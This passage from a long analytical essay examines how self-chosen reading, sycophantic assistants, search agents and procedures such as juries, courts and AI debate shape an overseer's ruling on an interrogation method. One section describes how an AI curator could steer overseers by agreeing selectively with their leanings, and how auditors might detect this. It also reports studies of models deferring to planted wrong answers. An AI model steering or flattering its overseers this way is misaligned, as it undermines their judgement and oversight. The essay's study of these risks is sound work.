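It is less clear whether people want more flattery than they already get. They liked the sycophantic chatbot better than one that challenged them, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Perhaps people want about as much agreement as current assistants give them. They can also recognise heavy flattery when asked. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (*d* = 2.32). But they seem to miss that an assistant that flatters them may also be giving them one side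 of the evidence.

Three months with such an assistant could change where else the overseer looks for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes how repeatedly discussing personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI, which reliably made people feel understood, changed their approach to friends and family. Hitchens agreed to be waterboarded because other people suggested it, and an overseer who finds colleagues tiresome after talking to her assistant is less likely to hear such a suggestion.

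### Steering by agreement

An agreeable assistant can entrench the overseer's views without any sign of steering. She chose the topic and typed the questions, and the answers match what she already thought, so she has no reason to suspect that anyone else influenced her. If the assistant contradicted her, she would be more likely to notice the bias, as people did in the experiments by Sharma and Rathje.

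A curator with a goal could exploit this by agreeing only with overseers who already lean towards the ruling it wants. Suppose an agreeable assistant has the same effect as self-chosen reading did in the invented experiment, where 100 overseers lean towards permitting the interrogation method and 100 lean against it. With balanced answers, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second permit it. With agreeable answers, 80 and 25 do. A curator who wants the method permitted gives agreeable answers to the first group and balanced answers to the second, and 120 of the 200 permit it. A curator who wants it banned does the reverse, and 85 permit it. The two totals differ by 35 rulings, although the assistant never argues against anyone's view and may never state a falsehood.

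Each conversation would look ordinary. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same prompts change over time. To catch selective agreement, auditors would have to pose as overseers with opposite leanings, ask the same questions, and compare how much of the other side's case the chatbot presents to each of them.

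## Tests of AI models that do their own searching

An overseer who distrusts her own reading could have an AI agent search the library, choose what to open and report a conclusion. An AI that acts on her reflective approval might also use a model to simulate what she would decide after three months, instead of consulting her, much as Christiano's 2012 design simulated a person. In both cases a model picks the evidence, so its search habits affect the verdict. To study those habits, researchers can run a model on the same question several times, changing only its starting view, and log every search.

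### A wrong answer planted before the search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran such a test on ten models. They wrote small fictional libraries of 19 to 29 very short documents, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents drawn from first-hand records name the right author, and three later ones name somebody else. A model could take eight actions, either searching or opening a document each time. In some runs it received only the question. In others the user added that they believed the answer was the author named in the later documents, but weren't sure and wanted the model to check.

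The table shows the effects of the wrong suggestion in percentage points. The last two columns show how much accuracy changed when the researchers also told the model either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis or to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Drop in runs that found opposing evidence | Drop in runs that opened it | Change from "seek contrary evidence" | Change from "read both sides" |
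|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
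| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | not tested | not tested |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty answers to compare. The last three models in the table lost no measurable accuracy. General ability can't fully explain the differences, since Sol, the stronger of the two GPT-5.6 models, lost almost as much accuracy as Luna.

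The models that lost accuracy went wrong at different points. Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the opposing documents. Luna put the suggested name into 79 per cent of its queries, up from 14 per cent, which narrowed them towards that answer. The search tool matched words, so queries containing the name returned documents containing it, whether the model favoured that answer or was only repeating the user. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but opened at least one in only 26 per cent of runs, compared with 58 per cent when the user suggested nothing.

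Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax generally opened the opposing evidence but still answered wrongly. About 45 per cent of the runs in which MiniMax opened it ended with the planted answer, compared with 23 per cent when nobody had planted one.

The instructions worked best on models that had failed to look. Telling Sol to seek contrary evidence recovered nearly all of its loss. The instruction to read both sides helped less, perhaps because it covers only candidates the model has already seen, and a narrow search can miss the other candidate altogether. GLM-5 became much more accurate while opening hardly any more opposing documents, so the instruction probably changed how it used them. MiniMax opened more of them and became less accurate. More reading was not enough to fix the problem, as with the overseer who checked only one side's arguments closely. Xiao and Yu treat these instruction results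 as exploratory.

### Deference or confirmation bias?

A model that follows a user's suggestion may be deferring to the user rather than defending a belief. Xiao and Yu say that trust in the user or sycophancy could explain their results as well as confirmation bias could. Deference can also help. When the user suggested the right author, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points.

They also had models state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6 and +9.5 points, and the only change they could distinguish from chance was GLM-5's improvement. The result is weak evidence that models don't cling to their own guesses, because the names in the test were invented. A model's guess would rarely have matched either candidate, and the library would have held nothing to support it. But a model guessing whether harsh interrogation works would find plenty of support for its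 guess in a real library.

When an overseer delegates her search to an agent, the distinction matters mainly because it affects the remedy. If the agent is deferring to her, she can leave her leaning out of the request. That doesn't work for a simulated overseer, because a simulation of her has to include her leaning.

### Search results in a different order

In the same study, Xiao and Yu found that the order of search results can steer a model's answer. They kept the same three results on the first page and changed only whether the document supporting the wrong answer or the one supporting the right answer came first. When models had three actions available, putting the document for the wrong answer first increased wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with usable data. When models received all the evidence in full and did no searching, order had no detectable effect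 on nine of the ten.

The models that chose their own reading were easier to steer than those that were given everything. The comparison is somewhat unfair to searching, because the searchers saw only snippets until they used an action to open a document, and the two tests differed in other ways. Still, Opus 5's runs show how the order of the documents led to wrong answers. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but it did in about 40% of the other 142.

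A model's past searches can also keep it from trying better ones. After ten fruitless searches, Qwen3-Next tried a more productive line of inquiry in 23.5 per cent of runs, compared with 87 per cent after ten neutral searches of the same length. Telling models that somebody else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference. This looks unlike the effect of commitment on what people choose to read, because the text of the fruitless searches seems to be enough to keep a model on the same line of inquiry, whoever is said to have written it.

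### Whether more thinking entrenches a model

A model can also drift towards its first view without reading anything. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured this using the rule that a correct reasoner's expected posterior equals the prior. If the rule holds, nobody can predict the direction of a change in belief from the starting belief. They therefore fitted the line

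change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. If M is 0.1, a run that starts at 80 per cent and one that starts at 20 per cent will end, on average, 66 points apart instead of 60.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. When models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the contested opinions, which are closer to the overseer's question and have no answer key to check against. Telling models to be critical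 of their prior opinion lowered the average across all the tests only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072.

In forecasting, higher scores went with worse predictions. A setup with a score near zero did slightly better than answering 50 per cent every time, and one with a score of 0.04 did worse.

Each score covers a single step, so the effect might build up as a model keeps thinking. At a score of 0.1 per step, a 20-point gap would grow to 32 points after five steps. But He and colleagues didn't compare short and long reasoning on the same questions. The least entrenched model was DeepSeek R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, but the researchers didn't study such models systematically. Having two copies of a model debate each other reduced entrenchment on average, though not for every model and subject.

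More thinking doesn't necessarily make a model test its ideas harder. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, most from 2025 or earlier, the number-rule puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, but let the models propose the test numbers themselves. Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41 per cent of games with its thinking mode on and 33 per cent with it off. Yet with thinking on, it proposed only one test that contradicted its current guess for every seven that fitted it, compared with one for every two with thinking off. In the original 1960 experiment, people who got the rule wrong at first had proposed about one for every four.

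A serious weakness of the Martingale Score is that a model that never changes its mind scores exactly zero, as would an overseer that rules without reading anything. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which uses the same rule as a training target, likewise warns that satisfying it doesn't guarantee well-calibrated beliefs. Sound reasoning can also produce a positive score, by making a model's opening statements firmer when they were too cautious. But higher scores are linked to worse forecasts, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation, at least in forecasting.

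Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found another flaw, which is that the judge's random errors push the score down. If the judge overestimates a starting belief, the next change will look too low. A simulated perfect reasoner scored −0.035 before they corrected for this. The earlier study's positive scores may therefore understate entrenchment.

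Akke and colleagues used the corrected measure to study five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the models chose chemistry and biology experiments and saw the results. All five overreacted to new data and showed no entrenchment. Perhaps models become entrenched when they have only their own thoughts and overreact when they receive measurements. Arguments may not have the same effect as measurements, though. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on reasoning puzzles and found significant confirmation bias in how they updated their conclusions in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

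### Reports with good citations and one side missing

Deep research agents search in many rounds and then write a report with citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked several of them 168 leading questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided if it had no statements supporting one of the two sides. In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 55 per cent for GPT-5's deep research mode to 95 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot. When they asked GPT-5 about the same debate from each direction, it gave a one-sided answer both times. Newer versions have replaced these systems, but the finding shows that the wording of an overseer's question can affect what a long, well-referenced report leaves out.

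Accurate citations don't reveal selective reading, because every source may support the sentence that cites it. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a public research agent 36 debate questions, each with a fixed pool of documents. They ran two versions of each search, one ranking the supporting documents first and the other the opposing ones, and both began with the same query. By the fourth round, 64 per cent of the pairs had different queries and 75 per cent had opened different sequences of documents. The stance of the first two documents the agent read differed by an average of 0.58 between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 (all against) to 1 (all for).

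They then corrected for the selection by recording how likely the agent had been to choose each document and giving more weight to the less likely choices. For example, if an agent is four times as likely to open a supporting document as an opposing one, counting each opposing document four times cancels the bias on average. Together with predictions about the unread documents, this weighting reduced the difference between the two rankings by 87 per cent, but by only 39 per cent on a set of medical questions.

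Salow's ideal reader makes the same kind of correction, but a human overseer can't say how likely she was to pick up each article. The method also can't correct for documents the agent had no chance of choosing, or for gaps a curator has left in the pool.

### Running the inquiry again from the other side

Because a model can start afresh, an overseer can have it repeat the same inquiry from the opposite starting view. She could give 100 copies of the agent the same question and library, then tell half that permitting the interrogation method is probably right and half that forbidding it is. If 45 of the first 50 recommend permitting it and only 15 of the second 50 do, the starting view decided many of the recommendations. Xiao and Yu's experiment includes a version of this check. Compared with no suggestion, Luna was 30.5 points more accurate after a correct suggestion and 43.5 points less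 accurate after a wrong one, a gap of about 74 points.

Averaging the two sets would hide the disagreement. It seems better to collect every document that any copy opened and give them all, in full, to a fresh copy with no starting view. The full-evidence test suggests that the order of the documents would then matter little, though its documents were only about a sentence long and its questions had right answers.

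Agreement between the two sets would show only that the starting view made little difference. If the search engine ranks one side first for everybody, all 100 copies may agree on the ruling the engine's owner wants. To detect this steering, a test must also vary the ranking, as *Search Shapes Conclusions* did. It may also need to vary publishers' names, since *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that swapping the source labels on news articles affected which articles models chose, and that telling models to avoid bias did little to stop it.

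Some other fixes would be impossible with a person. Akke and colleagues' models kept choosing experiments close to those already in their context, even though they mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning. Telling them to explore changed nothing. They searched more widely when the record of past experiments was hidden from them but they could still use a statistical tool that had learned from it. Retraining can also help. Jhaveri and colleagues trained a small model on answers it had given when told to think in opposites. It then solved 60 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems without the instruction, up from 33 per cent, when allowed up to five retries after a wrong answer.

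Requiring balanced search results is less dependable. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a quota of two documents for a proposal, two against and one neutral. On one question the search found no neutral document, so a third favourable one took its place.

Reruns are harder to interpret when the model is simulating the overseer herself. A copy that starts from the opposite view is simulating somebody else, whose approval the AI has no reason to follow. She can learn from the comparison how much the ruling depended on her leaning, but not which ruling is hers. The comparison could still supply real figures for the test adapted from Gloor, in which she hears how strongly self-chosen reading ties people like her to their first view. If she also gives a broad selection of reading to copies that share her leaning, she can see how often they reach a different ruling, and then decide whether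 she still wants to choose her own reading.

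## Courts, citizens' panels and other procedures that divide the choice

An overseer who learns that choosing her own reading would make her stick to her first view can give up only part of the choice. She could frame the question herself, for example, and let other people pick the sources. Courts and citizens' panels divide these powers in several ways, and researchers have tested some of the divisions.

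### Panels that choose their witnesses

In a Danish consensus conference, a small group of citizens questions experts about a contested technology and then reports its conclusions. According to the Context Institute, the group spends a weekend with a background paper that outlines the debate, and writes the questions it wants answered. The organising board then assembles experts with very different views to answer them. The Open University describes consensus conferences in which the lay members also select the experts, so practice seems to vary.

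The Australian foundation newDemocracy runs citizens' juries on public policy. According to the foundation's *What is a Citizens’ Jury?*, the organisers first ask jurors what they need to know and whom they would trust to tell them, then use the answers to choose speakers. More often, the officials who commission a panel choose its speakers. The UK government's *Innovation in Democracy Programme workshop evidence pack* describes assemblies that hear from neutral experts, stakeholders and advocates of all sides, so somebody has to decide what the sides are.

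*Choosing Expert Speakers* (Carson and Schecter, 2017) reviews newDemocracy's experience and finds faults in every arrangement for choosing speakers. Officials tend to invite people they know, and the press may suspect them of rigging the choice even when they have tried to be fair. Committees of specialists overlook some kinds of expertise. At a 1999 conference on genetically modified food, the lay members asked for an ethicist, which the committee hadn't thought of. Jurors with a free choice may name celebrities, or experts who will confirm what they already think. Large juries can also find it hard to choose. The more than 300 members of a South Australian jury on nuclear waste ranked possible speakers in a long and somewhat chaotic session.

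An interested party can also upset the balance by staying away. In 2000, the speakers from the drinks and packaging industry withdrew shortly before a citizens' jury on refundable deposits for drinks containers. The organisers told the experts who favoured deposits not to come either, and gave the jurors a library of written material instead. This kept the evidence balanced, but the industry's withdrawal also kept its opponents from addressing the jurors in person.

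These observations come from people who run juries, and they don't show whether jurors who choose their experts end up closer to their first views than jurors who don't. newDemocracy teaches its jurors about confirmation bias, but Carson and Schecter give no evidence that this changes which experts they pick. The Munich students who saw a record of their one-sided choices kept choosing the same way.

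Their advice on timing has better support. Jurors who choose experts at the start are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, so Carson and Schecter suggest first giving them basic information and material from stakeholders. This matches the antenna experiments, in which people learned best when they saw random examples before designing their own. The overseer could spend her first two weeks on introductions written by supporters and opponents of the interrogation method, then choose her own reading.

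### A judge who investigates and a judge who listens

Courts have divided the work between judge and parties for centuries. In much of continental Europe, the judge questions the witnesses, using a file that summarises what each one knows. In the Anglo-American system, the opposing parties call and question the witnesses, and the judge or jury mostly listens.

The investigating judge resembles an overseer who directs her own inquiry. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) explains that she can't ask useful questions without some idea of what happened, and that this idea shapes her questions and makes her more receptive to answers that fit it. A judge who only listens while lawyers present the evidence can suspend judgement for longer, but Damaska thinks this arrangement has drawbacks that lawyers who work under it rarely discuss. Both parties may prefer to leave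 out a relevant fact. A lawyer who prepares a witness may alter what the witness remembers, and hostile questioning can make a reliable witness look unreliable. The judge may also be unable to ask a question she badly wants to ask.

In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested whether opposing presentations counteract a judge's bias. Students judged whether a man had acted lawfully when he used force against someone who attacked him in a tavern. Half had first heard about a series of cases in which such force was mostly unlawful, which led them to expect guilt. Everyone then heard the same 50 facts, 25 on each side. Either one person read all of them, or a prosecutor and a defender each read their own side's. Students who expected guilt convicted more often when one person read everything than when two people split the facts. For the other students, the number of presenters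 made no significant difference.

Since the facts were identical, the labels must have mattered. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the team's later book, suggest that people discount what they hear from a known partisan but are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. If so, the labels helped the students make the kind of correction that Salow's ideal reader makes without help. An overseer might do better with two assistants that openly argue for opposite rulings than with one that summarises both sides in the same neutral tone.

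But the experiment is weaker evidence about investigating judges than it appears. The students in both versions only listened, so nobody chose any evidence. Damaska points out that the case had no established right answer, so the students who resisted their bias may have been the ones who got it wrong. Diamond and Zeisel add that the laboratory versions of the two systems differ far more than real courts do. European lawyers also suggest evidence, and may question witnesses after the judge has finished.

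### What opposing lawyers find and pass on

The same team next studied how evidence reaches the judge. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 law students buy facts about the tavern case and decide which to pass on to the judge. Some were told to win for a client, and others to help the judge reach a fair decision. The researchers controlled what share of the facts favoured each side.

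When only a quarter of the facts helped their side, students with a client bought an average of about 26 facts, compared with about 20 for those who served the court. When more of the facts favoured their client, they searched no harder than anyone else. They also gave the judge almost nothing that hurt their client. The table shows the balance of evidence that reached the judge.

| Lawyers | Evidence found | Evidence the judge heard |
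|---|---|---|
| Two serving the court | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two serving the court | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two opposed | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two opposed | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One with a client, one serving the court | 50–50 | 60–40 for the client |

Opposed lawyers therefore made a weak case look stronger than it was. This helps when the first evidence found is unrepresentative, but it misleads a judge when one side does have the better evidence. About the same number of different facts reached the judge under every arrangement, contrary to the usual claim that opposing lawyers uncover more. Diamond and Zeisel doubt that lawyers would make the extra effort in practice, since a busy lawyer with a weak case may settle it and work on a stronger one.

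The bottom row is the most worrying for the interrogation ruling. The security service can send a skilled advocate to the overseer, while detainees may have nobody to argue for them. If a neutral assistant presents the rest of the evidence, she will see a case that favours the service even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block and colleagues compared referees who ran the questioning with referees who left it to the parties. One party, who deserved to lose, held a hidden fact that would discredit him. When nobody else had any hint of it, the referees who ran the questioning uncovered the truth more often and decided more accurately. When the opponent had a clue about the fact, the result reversed. So the overseer should probably question officials herself if the service has buried a report and no outsider suspects it exists, but let a detainee's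 lawyer ask the questions if the lawyer has heard a rumour of it.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that when the decisive fact never came out, referees who had heard from opposing parties were more inclined to divide the money equally. An overseer who can't resolve two opposing cases might similarly permit the method under restrictions that neither side's evidence supports.

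### Why one neutral investigator may stop halfway

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) give an economic argument for hiring partisans when an employer can base pay on the final decision but not on how hard someone searched.

In an invented example, an overseer will change the current policy if she receives evidence on only one side, and keep it if she receives evidence on both sides or neither. Searching either side costs an investigator £100 of effort and finds evidence 40 per cent of the time. She pays him only when the policy changes, because otherwise he could earn the fee by doing nothing. If he searches one side, his chance of being paid is 40 per cent. Searching the other side as well raises it only to 48 per cent, because the policy stays the same if he finds evidence on both. The fee must therefore be £1,250 for the extra 8 percentage points to cover the £100 of effort,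 and she will pay £600 on average.

Suppose she instead hires two advocates and pays each one only if his side wins. If both search, each wins 24 per cent of the time, so a fee of about £417 covers each advocate's effort, and she pays about £200 on average for the same two searches. If searches succeeded half the time, the single investigator's second search wouldn't raise his chance of payment, and he wouldn't do it for any fee.

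An AI assistant that earns better ratings for clear answers has a similar incentive to stop after finding one side. Using advocates to remedy this brings back the problem of selective evidence, because an advocate who is paid to win has an incentive to hide what hurts his side. Other models differ on whether the adversarial or the inquisitorial system is better. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, concludes that an arbitrator does better by hearing the parties than by investigating, even if he is as well informed as they are on average. Block and Parker's referees didn't reason in the way Shin's model requires. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither system is always better in their model, because the parties know more but present only their most favourable evidence.

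The overseer should probably not act as one of the advocates. Spamann (2024) found that law students who had argued an assigned side made biased predictions about the case, and that reminding them to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect. This counts against the earlier suggestion that she write a reply to the best case against her ruling, because writing it might make her more confident in the ruling.

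### Real and assigned dissent

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), compared this with real disagreement by putting 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information.

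The groups' confidence seems to explain much of the effect, presumably because a real opponent made people less sure of themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the article-choice experiments that Hart and colleagues combined, where less confident people more strongly preferred material that agreed with them. The results may differ because people with doubts can avoid the other side when they read alone, but not when they are in a mixed group.

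Disagreement can also improve the decision itself. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. The groups made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion.

The overseer could therefore share her search with a colleague who really wants a ban, and both could add sources. She would give up some control over what she reads and when she stops. Such a colleague could also be hard to find in a security service, and whoever makes the appointment could choose a weak one.

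### Writing the search plan first

Medical researchers who review all the trials of a treatment usually write a protocol before they start. It states the question, the databases, the search terms and the rules for including a study. They often publish it, so that readers can see whether they changed the rules after seeing the results.

An overseer might plan four queries, two worded for each side, and commit to reading the first 20 results of each before she rules. She would keep all four powers but use them before she knew what she would find. The plan would prevent her from stopping as soon as the news is good, a habit that Chen and Heese observed.

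In the closest measurement, a caffeine study, Leung and Urminsky imposed a balanced query, which weakened the link between first and later beliefs by only about a fifth. A reading plan controls what the overseer reads but not how hard she looks for flaws in it. Medical reviewers deal with this by having two people separately assess each study against a checklist. If the overseer's second reader leaned the other way, the two would catch flaws that either would miss alone.

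The main drawback is that she writes the plan when she knows least, and her leaning can shape it. If she can never change it, she can't follow up a report she learns of later, but a plan she can change freely wouldn't constrain her. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes but require a written reason for each, since in earlier experiments people who had to justify their choice of articles showed a weaker preference for those that agreed with them.

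### Two AI models before a judge

An AI told to argue against the overseer acts as a devil's advocate, and may do it far better than a reluctant colleague. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate between AIs on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, for example that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after hearing from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some sessions two copies of the model debated and the participant could question both. In others a single copy argued for an answer that the researchers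 had assigned at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with one adviser. People with mainstream and sceptical views gained equally from debate.

A single adviser can strongly influence a judge's verdict. Among judges whose first answer was right, 90 per cent were still right after an adviser argued for the truth, but only 49 per cent after one argued against it. Among judges who started out wrong, 75 per cent ended up right with a truthful adviser and 19 per cent with a misleading one. Switching the adviser's side therefore changed the share of correct verdicts by about 40 percentage points in the first group and 56 in the second, although the judges could ask any questions they liked. A debate removes this particular influence because judges always hear both sides.

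Debate also left people's verdicts more dependent on their first answers. Among judges who began at least 70 per cent confident, 87 per cent of those who started right were still right after a debate, and 33 per cent of those who started wrong changed their minds, a gap of 54 points. With a single adviser, the figures were 73 and 42 per cent, a gap of 31 points. Much of the difference is welcome, because debate made people less likely to be talked out of a right answer. But confident people who started wrong were no more likely to correct themselves after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Neither group received a broad selection of reading, so the comparison can't show how much debate entrenches people.

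A larger experiment found a similar advantage on obscure scientific subjects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after people read a short debate, but ended near 50 per cent with a single adviser. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the debate judges did only modestly better than chance. Their confidence was informative, since those who were at least 75 per cent sure after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time.

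Using several judges helped if they voted. The majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debates and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Groups that also discussed the question gained nothing from doing so. If the overseer is a committee, its members might therefore do best to hear the same debate and vote without a long discussion.

The results are less encouraging for a simulated overseer. Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true or false general belief and had it judge debates. Debate raised its accuracy from 91 to 93 per cent when the belief was true and lowered it from 13 to 8 per cent when the belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro did correct some of its planted errors. Real differences among judges mattered for models too. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven different judges from 58 to 64 per cent, but it didn't help panels made up of copies of one model.

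Unlike all these questions, part of the overseer's question may have no right answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, though the judges were also models. If a company's training has left both debaters mildly in favour of harsh interrogation, the case for permitting it will be argued more persuasively, though the debate will still look balanced.

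### Who writes the required list

The table shows who would hold each power if the overseer used these procedures for her ruling.

| Procedure | Frames the question | Picks the sources | Sets the order | Decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish conference | Overseer | Organising board, or overseer | Organisers | Organisers |
| newDemocracy jury | Whoever commissions it | Overseer, with organisers | Organisers | Organisers |
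| Investigating judge | Overseer, within the charge | Overseer, from a prepared file | Overseer | Overseer |
| Opposing parties | The parties | The parties | Court rules | The parties |
| Dissenting colleague | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Search plan | Overseer, in advance | The plan | The plan | The plan |
| AI debate | Whoever words the motion | The debating models | Debate rules | Debate rules |
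| Required reading list | Overseer | The list's author, then overseer | Overseer | Overseer, after the list |

A required list leaves the overseer more choice than most of the other procedures do, because she still sets the order and can add whatever she likes. But it makes the list's author a curator. In the four-argument example near the beginning, reading the whole library led her to forbid the practice. Suppose the list requires both arguments for permitting it but only one of the two for forbidding it. She then ends at +1 instead of −1 and permits it, although everything she read was honest and both sides were represented. She could still find the missing argument herself, but she has little reason to look for it. Broadening her search results, or instructing an AI agent to read both sides, has the same drawback, because somebody has to decide what counts as broad and which sides exist.

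Each side could nominate its own items, much as newDemocracy now asks stakeholders to help identify experts. Campaigners for a ban would then supply the missing argument. But this protects only the sides that someone thought to invite, and a person who thinks the service has no right to decide the matter may be on neither side.

It would also help to publish a single list for all overseers who face the question. Whoever writes it can't tailor it to each overseer's leanings, as the selectively agreeable assistant did. They could still push everyone in the same direction, but people on every side could read the list and point out what was missing.
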